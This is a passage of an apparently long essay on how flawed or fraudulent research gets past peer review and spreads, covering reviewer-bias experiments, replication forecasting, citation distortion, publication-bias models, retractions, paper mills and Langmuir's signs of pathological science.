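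A better defence of Mahoney's reviewers is that a result that contradicts a lot of good evidence is more likely to be wrong, so it makes sense to look harder for a mistake in it, as psychologists did with Bem's experiments on precognition. But the reviewers were judging identical procedures, and an unexpected result doesn't make a procedure worse. And if specialists examine only surprising results carefully, they are more likely to miss false results that fit their expectations, as Schön made sure his did.

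### Names, institutions and equations

The best-known experiment on prestige is hard to interpret. Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci (1982), in *Peer-Review Practices of Psychological Journals*, chose 12 articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments. They replaced the names of the researchers and universities with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and submitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Editors or reviewers recognized three of the articles. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in the methods.

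Peters and Ceci had no comparison group that received the articles with prestigious names attached, so their experiment can't show whether the journals had first accepted the articles because of the famous universities. The journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions. If each of the nine articles had that chance of rejection, the journals would reject at least eight of them 44% of the time, even if names made no difference. The experiment is better evidence that reviewers disagree, since different reviewers of the same article reached opposite conclusions.

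In *Nobel and Novice*, Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) compared reviews of the same paper under different author names. They used a new finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known research associate. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it, and over 500 did. Reviewers saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's or no name. Among those who had agreed to take part before seeing any name, 23% recommended rejection when shown Smith's name, 48% when shown no name and 65% when shown Inoua's.

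The difference between 23% and 65% is very large for reviewers who had the whole argument in front of them, even though they could reasonably trust Smith more on things the paper did not show, such as whether he had run the analysis carefully. The experiment used one paper in one field, and nobody knew how good the paper was, so it measures how much the name mattered but not which group of reviewers was right.

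Hiding authors' names does not seem to help reviewers find errors. In Godlee and colleagues' experiment, reviewers who were not told the authors' names found no more weaknesses than those who were. The blinded reviewers were less likely to recommend rejection, though this result was barely statistically significant. *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), a trial at one medical journal, found that reviewers wrote slightly better reviews when the authors' names and institutions were removed (3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.1). A later trial at five journals, also in the Peer Review Congress abstracts, found almost no difference. Many reviewers in these trials guessed who the authors were, which would have weakened any benefit.

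Technical language can also impress people who do not understand it. In *The Nonsense Math Effect*, Kimmo Eriksson (2012) showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the summaries of two published papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology. He added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper to one summary, chosen at random. Among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, 62% rated the summary with the equation higher. Among those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, 46% did, about the 50% expected if the equation made no difference.

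The participants were paid volunteers reading short summaries online, and a reviewer with the full paper might ask what the equation was for. But the result is consistent with the Sokal affair, in which editors with no training in mathematics accepted an article containing puns about set theory.

### Whether missed errors mean that review has failed

Some reviewers think counting planted errors is unfair. They say their job is to tell an editor whether a paper is interesting, clear and worth publishing, and that someone who has found a fatal flaw has no reason to list six more. One reviewer who had unknowingly taken part in a *BMJ* test made this complaint in a letter to Times Higher Education. The reviewer had told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted. Counting errors would give this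 reviewer three out of eight, even though the report gave the editors what they needed.

Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped in this way, and the reviewers' recommendations support the complaint. Untrained reviewers found fewer than a quarter of the major errors in the second paper, but 76% of these reviewers recommended rejecting it. Two such reviewers judging independently would both fail to recommend rejection only about 6% of the time. The figure would be 17% in Baxt's experiment, where about 41% of reviewers did not recommend rejection. By this measure, reviewers are much better at stopping bad papers than at finding their errors.

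However, the most worrying results can't be explained by reviewers stopping once they had decided to reject a paper. The 15 people who wanted to accept Baxt's paper had every reason to keep looking, yet they found the fewest errors. Nearly all of Emerson's reviewers recommended publishing the positive version, and they found fewer than one in ten of its errors. Some may have thought the errors too small to mention, but reviewers mentioned the same errors more often in the version where the treatment made no difference.

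In a survey of clinical journals reported in the Peer Review Congress abstracts, 97% of the editors who replied gave high ratings to criteria such as the validity of the data in deciding what to publish. Yet only 33% of the forms they gave reviewers covered important points of study design, 42% covered statistics and 7% covered how the researchers had measured things. Many reviewers may have missed errors partly because the journals hadn't asked them to look. The survey is almost 30 years old and covers only medicine.

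The error counts are therefore a poor guide to how many bad papers get published, but they do suggest that reviewers' approval of a paper is weak evidence that its details are correct.

### Betting on replications

Forecasters estimate how likely a finding is to replicate and, unlike reviewers, do not have to say what is wrong with it. Researchers can collect these estimates through a prediction market, in which forecasters trade contracts that pay $1 if a replication succeeds. A price of 70 cents implies about a 70% chance of success.

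A forecaster's accuracy means little without a baseline, such as the score from making the same prediction every time. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) points out that only about 25% of social psychology findings had replicated, so anyone who always bet on failure would have been right 75% of the time. The early markets look less impressive when judged this way:

- Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015) ran markets on 41 of the psychology studies that Nosek's group repeated. The traders were right about 71% of them. Only 16 replicated, so always predicting failure would have been right 61% of the time.
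- Colin Camerer and colleagues (2016) tested 18 economics experiments. The traders thought that every one would probably replicate, and 11 did. Their score of 61% was exactly what anyone would have got by always predicting success.
- Camerer and colleagues (2018) tested 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The traders were right about 18 of them, or 86%, when always predicting success would have scored 62%.

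Michael Gordon and colleagues later combined the results of the early prediction markets. Twardy (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, reports that the markets were right about 73% of 103 findings. About half had replicated, so making the same prediction for every finding would have been right about half the time. This is good evidence that researchers have some ability to tell which findings are weak. However, according to Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, the traders overestimated the replication rate by an average of 14 percentage points.

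Chandrashekar and colleagues found similar optimism when they ran prediction markets on 28 classic studies of social psychology and decision making. The traders expected 70% to replicate, and 57% did. Market prices correlated only moderately with the outcomes, at 0.43.

Non-specialists have some of this knowledge too, apparently because some findings that fail to replicate sound implausible. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues, interviewed in Social Science Space's *What Does It Mean if the Public Is Decent at Predicting Replication* (2020), gave 233 people without a psychology doctorate short descriptions of 27 findings. Participants correctly predicted 59% of the replication outcomes, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was.

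### SCORE's human forecasters

SCORE, the project whose replications of social science papers succeeded about half the time, tested forecasting on a much larger scale. Two teams collected forecasts for about 3,000 papers. One team, Replication Markets, used surveys and prediction markets. The other, repliCATS, asked small groups to discuss each claim and then combined the members' estimates mathematically.

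*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compares both sets of forecasts with the results of 37 replications. Replication Markets was right 73% of the time and repliCATS 68%, though the figures vary somewhat with the measure of success. Across SCORE, 55% of claims replicated, so if these 37 were typical, always predicting success would have been right about 55% of the time. With so few replications, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so repliCATS may not have beaten this baseline. The New York Times reports a similar accuracy of about three-quarters for 132 replications, which is stronger evidence that the experts did better than chance.

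Both teams also scored 0.76 for how well they ranked the claims. This is the probability that they gave a randomly chosen claim that replicated a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen claim that did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

The forecasters did worse when they judged whole fields. Social Science Space's *Using Prediction Markets to Forecast Replication Across Fields* (2020) describes a survey in which researchers expected economics to have the highest replication rate (58%) and psychology and education the lowest (42%). In SCORE's replications, education had the highest rate and economics the lowest. That order could be due to chance, but it doesn't support economics' better reputation.

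An accuracy of 73% is useful for deciding which findings to check first. Suppose an agency has 100 findings, of which 50 would replicate, and its forecasters correctly classify 73% of each group. If the agency trusts only the findings they expect to replicate, it will keep about 37 that would replicate and 13 that would not, and discard 13 that would have replicated. That is better than trusting all 100, but an official could not safely base a policy on any single finding the agency kept.

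### Machine forecasts

Early results for statistical models were encouraging too. In *Predicting the Replicability of Social Science Lab Experiments*, Adam Altmejd and colleagues (2019) trained models on 131 earlier replications, using information such as sample size and the strength of the original effect. The models then correctly predicted the outcomes of 15 (71%) of the 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, only two more than if they had predicted that every experiment would replicate.

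SCORE's three automated systems did much worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems could not distinguish claims that would replicate from claims that would not. One system used a market in which computer programs traded with one another, and the others analysed the structure of a paper's arguments or its links to other work.

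The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) then invited outside teams to use any automated method, including large language models, to estimate the probability that each claim would replicate. The organizers graded the forecasts by Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

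This score penalizes overconfidence. Suppose 70% of a set of claims replicate. A forecaster who gives each claim an 80% chance scores 0.7 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.22, which beats the baseline. A forecaster who gives each claim a 95% chance scores 0.27, which is worse than knowing nothing, even though both forecasters correctly thought the claims would probably replicate.

| Round | Claims | Teams that beat a constant 50% | Gap in replication rate between the most and least trusted fifths |
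|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 45 points (78% and 33%) |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 32 points (61% and 29%) |

These figures slightly overstate the teams' performance because each team could submit several sets of forecasts and only its best set is used. The improvement after the first round was still large. In the third round, the models still separated stronger claims from weaker ones, but many were overconfident. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that the teams had got used to replication rates of 52% and 55%, whereas only 46% of the new claims replicated.

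### Why SCORE looked like a disappointment

In 2021 Twardy, who led Replication Markets, thought that 80% to 90% accuracy should be possible, partly because the earlier traders had received no feedback. SCORE's forecasters did not reach that, but they did about as well as the traders in the early markets, so the two sets of results for human forecasters largely agree. The early successes, particularly the 86% accuracy on a set of only 21 experiments, had raised expectations.

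Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, report a typical correlation with replication outcomes of 0.23 across SCORE's various human and machine forecasts, compared with 0.58 in the combined early markets. The 0.23 is not a fair measure of how well people did because it includes the machine forecasts.

The results for machines do conflict, but the tests differed in important ways. Altmejd's models were trained on laboratory experiments and then tested on more laboratory experiments. SCORE covered research ranging from psychology experiments to analyses of government statistics. There were also few replication outcomes to train SCORE's systems on, so Rajtmajer and colleagues designed them to predict human experts' judgments. A system that predicted those judgments perfectly would still have been wrong about a quarter of the time.

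The competition's results suggest the same explanation. In the first round, teams trained their models on older replication projects and failed on SCORE's claims. They did well in the second round, after the organizers gave them the outcomes of the first. The third round used claims from a separate project on health behaviour, and the results became less reliable again. The models may have learned what weak findings looked like in one collection of papers rather than what makes findings weak in general. Other things also changed between rounds, including the teams and their methods, and 41 claims are too few to be sure.

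Brian Nosek told The New York Times in April 2026 that the machines were "picking up some kind of signal" but were not accurate enough to use on their own. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* says models would have to score below 0.20 consistently before automated forecasts could be a workable way to evaluate research.

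## How false results spread and how long they last

Researchers have some sense of which findings are weak, but little of this appears in the literature. Readers see how many papers state a claim and how confidently, and both can increase without new evidence.

### A claim built by citation

Sporadic inclusion body myositis is a muscle disease. At least 200 journal articles described it as likely or certain that patients' muscle fibres produce and are damaged by β amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced this belief through 242 papers and the 675 citations between them.

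Ten of the papers contained the experimental data that mattered most. Four supported the claim, all from one laboratory. They did not report how many fibres were affected, and their chemical tests could not reliably tell β amyloid from the larger protein it comes from. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28. The other seven patients had at most five affected fibres, whereas a typical biopsy section contains thousands. Two more of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones.

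The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, and the six critical ones received 6%. Authors left out the critical results, and nobody published a rebuttal of them. The laboratory that had produced some of these results also left them out.

Review articles then spread the claim further. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while critical citations reached only 21. Most citation chains ran through a few reviews that contained no data of their own. An author who relied on those reviews might never have heard of the critical papers, so many who repeated the claim were probably sincere.

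Authors also stated the claim with more certainty as they repeated it. One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it while stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Another paper had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three reviews cited it as confirmation. Greenberg also obtained nine research proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health and found biased or invented support for the claim in eight.

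When Greenberg altered the citation network on a computer so that authors cited critical papers as readily as supportive ones, five of the six critical papers became as central as the supportive ones. He did not test the claim experimentally, and he studied only this one claim, which he had chosen himself. His work therefore shows how citation can turn a weak claim into an apparent fact, but not how often this happens.

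### Following a false claim through a model

Even readers who take account of every published paper can go wrong if negative results stay unpublished. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016) modeled this mathematically in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*. In their model, researchers test one claim repeatedly, and journals publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones. Readers update their belief after each paper as if nothing were missing. Testing stops when readers are nearly certain that the claim is true or that it is false.

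In the model, readers' belief depends on the numbers of positive and negative papers:

odds that the claim is true = starting odds × ((1 − β)/α)^(positive papers) × (β/(1 − α))^(negative papers)

Suppose a claim is false, the false-positive rate (α) is 5%, power (1 − β) is 60%, and readers start at even odds that the claim is true. Each positive paper multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.05 = 12. Each negative paper divides them by only about 2.4, because a study with 60% power often misses a real effect.

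Now suppose that researchers publish one in ten of their negative results. Of every 1,000 tests, 50 give a false positive and 950 are negative, so 50 positive and 95 negative papers appear. About a third of the published papers support a false claim. If one positive paper appears for every two negative ones, belief changes like this:

| Papers published | Positive | Negative | Readers' belief that the claim is true |
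|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 92% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 68% |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 82% |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 95% |
| 19 | 7 | 12 | 99.9% |

After 19 papers, the readers accept the claim as a fact, although 12 of the papers reported evidence against it. Those 12 represent about 120 negative tests, most of them unpublished. A reader who knew how many tests were unpublished would put the chance that the claim is true at less than one in a billion. The order of results also matters, since three positive papers in a row at the start would have been enough for readers to accept the claim.

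Nissen and colleagues find that, with these error rates, a false claim will probably be accepted unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. Below that level, demanding more evidence helps little, because the average new paper makes the false claim look more likely. Selective analysis makes the problem worse by producing more false positives than readers allow for.

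A publication rate of one in ten for negative results is plausible. Nissen and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. Companies and researchers published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive. Of the 24 negative trials, they published three as negative and presented another five as positive. But these were commercial drug trials, and the rate in other fields is mostly unknown.

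Real readers would surely hesitate over a claim that 12 of 19 papers contradicted, and researchers often lose interest in a disputed claim before anyone settles it. Negative results can also become easier to publish once a claim is famous, as they did for ego depletion. When Nissen and colleagues added this effect to the model, far fewer false claims gained acceptance. They think the model fits modest facts that rest on one or two dozen studies, but not conclusions with far more evidence, such as the link between smoking and cancer.

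### Citations after a failed replication

Researchers keep citing findings that failed to replicate, and few mention the failure. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) counted citations of 80 papers whose findings were retested in three large replication projects in psychology, economics and general science. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not change significantly after the replications were published. Of the later papers that cited a failed finding, only 12% acknowledged the failure.

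Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors may accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, and interesting results attract citations. They could not test this explanation. Even if reviewers treat every paper alike, surprising results may be more likely both to be wrong and to get attention.

The press release misreported a difference of 153 citations as a multiple, saying that papers that cannot be replicated "are cited 153 times more". Ting and Gelman (2024) point out this mistake in *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, a blog post named after the paper. They also object to sorting papers into replicable and nonreplicable by whether a single replication was statistically significant.

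The second objection is more serious. When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy compared citations with the size of the replicated effect instead, the relationship was in the same direction but not quite significant (*p* = 0.057). The choice of measure can change which papers count as failures. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that the typical correlation between two measures of success in the SCORE project was only 0.51.

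In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They estimated how many citations each would have received without the failure, rather than comparing different kinds of paper. The average fell by 14%, from about 24 citations a year to 21. The size of the immediate drop depended on the statistical model, but every version also showed a gradual decline that grew over time. Other things may have contributed, such as growing doubts about psychology's older methods.

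These findings can be reconciled. A paper can lose a seventh of its citations and still have more than a paper that replicated, and a sample of 80 papers could easily be too small to show a change of that size. Failed replications probably make researchers more cautious, but only slowly and slightly.

Readers outside the field get even less warning. A pilot count from May 2026, *Wikipedia citations to FReD replication pairs*, covered 422 studies that English Wikipedia cites and that other researchers have tried to replicate. Only 54 of them (13%) had a replication cited in the same article. The count includes successful replications, which editors have less reason to mention.

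### How long retraction takes

Retraction is a much clearer signal than a failed replication, but it usually comes late. Steen, Casadevall and Fang examined 2,047 retracted biomedical papers in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (2013) and found that retraction took about 33 months on average. The average was about 50 months for papers published up to 2002 and 24 months for later ones. Journals may have become faster, but part of the difference comes from the method, since a recent paper could be in the sample only if its journal had retracted it quickly.

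Many authors cite retracted papers without mentioning the retraction. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2021) collected about 13,000 passages that cited biomedical papers after their retraction, and only about 5% of the passages mentioned the retraction. Some of the citing authors had probably read the paper before it was retracted or taken the reference from someone else's reference list.

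Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, found that highly cited papers lost a larger share of their citations after retraction than obscure ones. This fits a theory that news of a retraction travels further when more people know the original result. An obscure false paper may mislead fewer people, but those people are less likely to hear about the retraction.

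### The Alzheimer's paper of 2006

In 2006, Sylvain Lesné and Karen Ashe of the University of Minnesota and several colleagues published a paper in *Nature* about mice bred to develop memory problems. They reported that the animals' brains contained a particular cluster of β amyloid molecules, which they named amyloid-beta star 56. They purified it and injected it into healthy young rats, whose memory then got worse. Many researchers already suspected that small, soluble clusters did more harm than the large plaques seen in Alzheimer's patients' brains, and the paper seemed to identify a specific cluster that did so.

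Much of the evidence consisted of western blots, images that show proteins as dark bands sorted by size. Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, noticed signs that someone had altered some of the bands. The journalist Charles Piller reported Schrag's concerns in *Science* in July 2022. *Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024, 18 years after publishing it. By then it had more than 2,000 citations. Ashe agreed to the retraction and accepted that someone had manipulated images, but she maintained that the cluster was real. Her laboratory has published new experiments that support its existence. Lesné did not agree to the retraction.

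The signs of alteration were visible in the published figures, but only on close examination. Another reason for doubt was that some laboratories could not find the cluster, including that of Dennis Selkoe at Harvard, a leading supporter of the theory that β amyloid causes Alzheimer's disease. As in Schön's case, these failures did not lead to a public accusation of manipulation.

The amyloid theory as a whole did not depend on the fake result, though some people concluded from the news that it did. The theory was well established by the early 1990s, and its strongest support is genetic, since people who inherit certain mutations affecting β amyloid develop the disease unusually young. Other laboratories had described harmful soluble clusters before 2006. Lecanemab and donanemab, two antibody drugs that modestly slow patients' decline, target other forms of the protein. Patients and doctors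 may reasonably doubt that the theory should be dominant, given how small the drugs' benefits are, but the retraction adds little reason for doubt.

Research on this cluster depended on the paper, and it took up grants and years of work at Minnesota and elsewhere. The paper also encouraged the wider search for toxic clusters, but that influence is much harder to measure. Many of those 2,000 citations were probably made in passing, so the total may exaggerate how much other work relied on the result. The total can also understate this reliance. Good Science Project's *Back and Forth on the Value of Replication* describes how a few papers build on an original result, dozens more build on those, and later authors cite only the newer work.

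### Paper mills

A paper mill sells authorship to researchers who need publications. It makes money by producing papers quickly, so it does not need a famous result. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) describe how the business works in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*. Mills appear to write from templates, changing the gene, drug or type of cancer each time, and add invented data or reused images. The listed authors may never have worked together. A mill can send one manuscript to several journals at once, cite its own earlier papers, and bribe editors. At least one mill has charged more for papers in journals with higher impact factors.

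Earlier estimates put the number of suspected mill papers at more than 400,000 over 20 years, and their share of papers in biology and medicine at about 3%. After buying the publisher Hindawi, Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers and closed 19 journals. Richardson and colleagues (2025) estimated that the number of suspected mill papers was doubling about every year and a half, while the number of retractions took more than three years to double.

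Scancar and colleagues tried to measure how common paper-mill papers are in cancer research. They trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted mill papers and an equal number of papers they presumed genuine, then used it to screen 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 261,245, or 9.9%. The share flagged rose from about 1% of each year's papers in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. The model also flagged more than 10% of the 2022 papers in the top tenth of journals by impact factor.

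A flag means only that a paper's wording resembles that of retracted mill papers. In tests, the model flagged 87% of suspected mill papers and between 1% and 4% of those presumed genuine. Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when most papers are genuine. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers come from mills and the model flags 4% of the rest. It will flag 87 mill papers and 36 genuine ones, so about 30% of its flags will be wrong. If only 30 of the 1,000 come from mills, about 60% of its flags will be wrong.

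The same error rates can be used to roughly correct the total. If the model wrongly flags 4% of genuine papers, a flagged share of 9.9% implies that about 7% of cancer papers come from mills. If it wrongly flags 1%, about 10% come from mills. Both figures are well above the earlier 3% for biology and medicine, though mills may favour cancer research because some of its experiments are easy to fake.

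The correction assumes that the model's error rates hold for ordinary papers, which is doubtful because the presumed genuine papers came mostly from four elite journals or from Nordic and Taiwanese researchers. The model flagged 36% of cancer papers from Chinese institutions, compared with 2% of American ones, but its tests included few genuine Chinese papers and none from ordinary journals. Scancar and colleagues note that most of the mill papers it missed were Chinese. This suggests that the model does not simply flag Chinese authors, but it does not show how often the model wrongly flags honest papers from ordinary Chinese laboratories.

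Better evidence that the model detects more than writing style comes from 873 cancer papers in which other researchers had already found cell lines or genetic sequences that were wrong or unverifiable. The model flagged about 72% of these papers from their titles and abstracts alone, without any information about these errors. Three journals now use it to select submissions for closer checking, and people make the final decisions.

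The number of flagged papers fell slightly after 2022. Publishers may have become better at stopping mills, or the database may not yet have included all recent papers. The mills may also have started using AI to write papers that a model trained on their old templates does not detect.

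## Features that helped false work pass

The chemist Irving Langmuir and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber proposed well-known theories of why specialists accept false work. Langmuir listed the signs of what he called "pathological science", and Sperber described a "guru effect". Each theory fits some of the historical cases well and others hardly at all.

### Langmuir's signs and N-rays

Langmuir, who had won a Nobel prize, gave a talk in 1953 about honest scientists who fool themselves. The transcript, *Pathological Science* (Langmuir, 1968), lists six signs:

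1. A barely detectable cause produces the largest effect, and a stronger cause does not increase it.
2. The effect is close to the limit of what anyone can detect, or it takes very many measurements to show it.
3. The researchers claim great accuracy.
4. They propose fantastic theories that contradict experience.
5. They answer criticism with excuses made up on the spot.
6. The ratio of supporters to critics rises to around 50% and then gradually falls to nothing.

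In 1903, René Blondlot announced that he had discovered a new form of radiation, which he called N-rays. He looked for them by watching whether a small spark or a faintly glowing screen became slightly brighter. APS's *September 1904* explains that people were ready to believe him because he was a respected member of the French Academy of Sciences, physicists expected more discoveries like X-rays, and the French were proud to have a radiation of their own after a German had discovered X-rays. Researchers soon published hundreds of papers on N-rays. According to the chemist Irving Langmuir, a brick could supposedly store the rays, but ten bricks had no more effect than one.

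Hines's *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?* reprints the letter in which Robert Wood described his 1904 visit to the laboratory. The experimenters said an aluminium prism spread the rays into a spectrum, in which they could locate features to within a tenth of a millimetre. The rays came through a slit 2 or 3 millimetres wide, so this precision made no sense. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the readings stayed the same. He also asked the experimenters to tell from the screen which way round he had placed the prism. They were wrong all three times and blamed fatigue. Someone guessing would do that badly one time in eight, so this test proves little, but the readings without the prism are very strong evidence against the reported spectrum.

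In 1929, Langmuir tested a physicist named Barnes at Columbia University. Barnes was counting flashes on a screen and believed that changing a voltage by a hundredth of a volt changed the count. Langmuir whispered to the assistant to change the voltage without telling Barnes, and the counts did not match the voltage changes. Barnes immediately suggested that gas in the tube explained the mismatch.

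Several of Langmuir's signs fit later cases. Bem's evidence for precognition was a success rate only slightly above chance, and Schön had an excuse whenever colleagues asked for samples. But Schön's and Stapel's effects were large and clear, because someone who invents data can make an effect as strong as they like. Langmuir was describing cases with "no dishonesty involved", so testing his list on fraud is unfair, though it also fails for some honest mistakes. Ego depletion agreed with everyday experience, and Kempe's proof had no critics for eleven years.

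The signs also fit some true discoveries. After the talk, a listener pointed out that they would apply to the theory of relativity, which astronomers had tested by measuring tiny angles near the edge of the sun. Langmuir replied that true effects soon become clearer. Physicists were making precise measurements of X-ray wavelengths within three or four years of the first reports, while most false effects stay doubtful for much longer. This test is reasonable for historians, but reviewers have to judge a paper sooner.

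Bauer (2002), in *‘Pathological Science’ is not Scientific Misconduct*, gives more examples. Atomic clocks involve claims of extreme accuracy, and much of modern cosmology contradicts ordinary experience. Bauer adds that Blondlot had earned praise for measuring the speed of X-rays by the same method, judging the brightness of sparks by eye. In a 2004 lecture at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, the physicist Brian Josephson complained that people use Langmuir's list to dismiss claims without examining the evidence. He compared this to how most scientists had dismissed continental drift. Both men sympathize with unorthodox research, but their examples are sound.

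### The guru effect

In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber argues that readers who trust an author often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp." When they praise the work, others take the praise as a further reason to trust the author, so the author's reputation can grow even if nobody has understood the work.

Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues tested part of this idea on 10,195 people in 24 countries. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes how participants read meaningless New Age statements attributed to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. They rated the physicist's statements higher, and *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* reports that the difference was largest among atheists. The supposed author's profession therefore affects how people judge an obscure statement. But every statement was obscure, so the experiment can't show whether obscurity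 itself impresses anyone.

*From Complexity to Clarity* (2024) compared complex summaries of real research with simpler ones written by a language model. Members of the public thought the scientists were more intelligent when the summary was complex, but more credible and trustworthy when it was simple. When the researchers used 20 pairs of summaries instead of five, the difference in perceived intelligence remained, but the difference in credibility was only marginally significant and the difference in trustworthiness was not significant. Difficult writing may therefore make scientists seem more intelligent without making people believe them.

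The guru effect describes well how mathematicians treated Voevodsky's hardest arguments. It fits the Sokal hoax less well, since the editors thought his article clumsy rather than profound and mainly valued having a physicist as its author. It does not explain the success of Schön, Stapel or the MIT study of AI in materials research, because readers understood those claims but could not tell whether the experiments had taken place.

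### Comparing the cases

The table compares eight cases by the features that may have helped the false work pass. "Prestige" means trust that comes from a name or an institution rather than from the work itself. A question mark means the public record is inconclusive. The last column shows whether experiments on readers or reviewers support the feature's role.

| Feature | N-rays | Schön | MIT AI study | Sokal | Dog park paper | Bem | Kempe | Paper mills | Experimental support |
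|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits what readers expect or want | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | no | yes | partly | yes |
| Borrowed prestige | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Evidence only the author can see | partly | yes | yes | no | yes | partly | no | yes | no |
| Fluent use of the field's language | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly |
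| Revision to meet objections | no | yes | ? | no | yes | ? | no | ? | no |
| Costly replication | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | partly | no |
| Sheer volume | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no |

Some entries are debatable. Bem, for example, offered other researchers his software, but they could not see which analyses he had considered and dropped. Fluent language is the only feature that appears in every column. The computer-generated SCIgen papers show that even fluent nonsense can be accepted when nobody reads it.

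The experimental evidence is best for the first two features. Mahoney's reviewers rated identical methods higher when they liked the result, and far fewer reviewers rejected a finance paper when it carried a Nobel laureate's name. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) found a more limited effect of status. When researchers learned how often others had cited a paper, low counts reduced their ratings of its quality, but high counts made little difference. Validity ratings moved in the same direction, but not significantly.

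The evidence on language is mixed. Eriksson's irrelevant equation impressed people from the humanities and social sciences but not those trained in mathematics or science.

The evidence for the other four features comes from case histories. Greenberg's citation network and Nissen's model suggest how repetition can make a false claim look established, but neither was an experiment on readers. The effect of revision would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could send flawed papers to reviewers, let a random half of the authors answer the objections with invented data, and compare the two groups' acceptance rates.

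The table covers mostly famous cases, so prestige may be less common in false work generally than it is among these cases.

### Do these features distinguish false work from true?

The table contains no sound papers, so it can't show whether these features are rarer in true work. Most are probably common there too. Honest scientists write fluently, revise their papers when reviewers object and run experiments that are expensive to repeat. Hidden evidence is common too, since most of the papers the SCORE project checked had no data available.

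Suppose 200 of 1,000 striking claims are false, and a certain feature appears in 90% of the false claims and 80% of the true ones. The feature then appears in 180 false claims and 640 true ones. Finding it in a claim raises the probability that the claim is false only from 20% to 22% (180 of 820), but someone who had studied only the false claims would think it an excellent warning sign.

If another feature appears in 80% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones, 160 false claims and 160 true ones have it. Finding it raises the probability to 50%. This feature is less common in false work than the first one but much more useful, because what matters is the ratio between the two rates:

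odds that the claim is false = starting odds × (rate in false claims / rate in true claims)

The third row of the next table adds a feature that rarely appears in false work and almost never in true work. All the rates are invented.

| Rate in false claims | Rate in true claims | Chance the claim is false if the feature is present | Chance if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% |
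| 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 83% | 18% |

Identical noise in supposedly separate measurements is probably like the feature in the third row. Finding it is strong evidence that a paper is false, but most false papers do not have it, so its absence is little reason to trust a paper.

A feature that is more common in true claims than in false ones is evidence that a claim is true. Prestige may be such a feature. If well-known laboratories make fewer mistakes, readers are right to trust them more on average, even though this trust helped Schön's false work pass.

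The starting probability that a claim is true also matters. The Skeptic's Dictionary cites the physicist Alan Cromer's point that real discoveries contrary to all previous experience are very rare. If 99% of such claims are false, one that lacks the feature in the second row still has about a 96% chance of being false.

Researchers have measured such rates for only a few features, including obscure writing. Markowitz and Hancock compared 253 papers retracted for fraud with the same number of unretracted papers, matched by journal and year where possible, according to Science News' *Analysis gives a glimpse of the extraordinary language of lying*. They scored each paper on measures such as jargon, abstract language and readability. Retraction Watch's *Can linguistic patterns identify data cheats?* reports that the fraudulent papers were significantly more obscure, and that more obscure papers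 tended to have more references.

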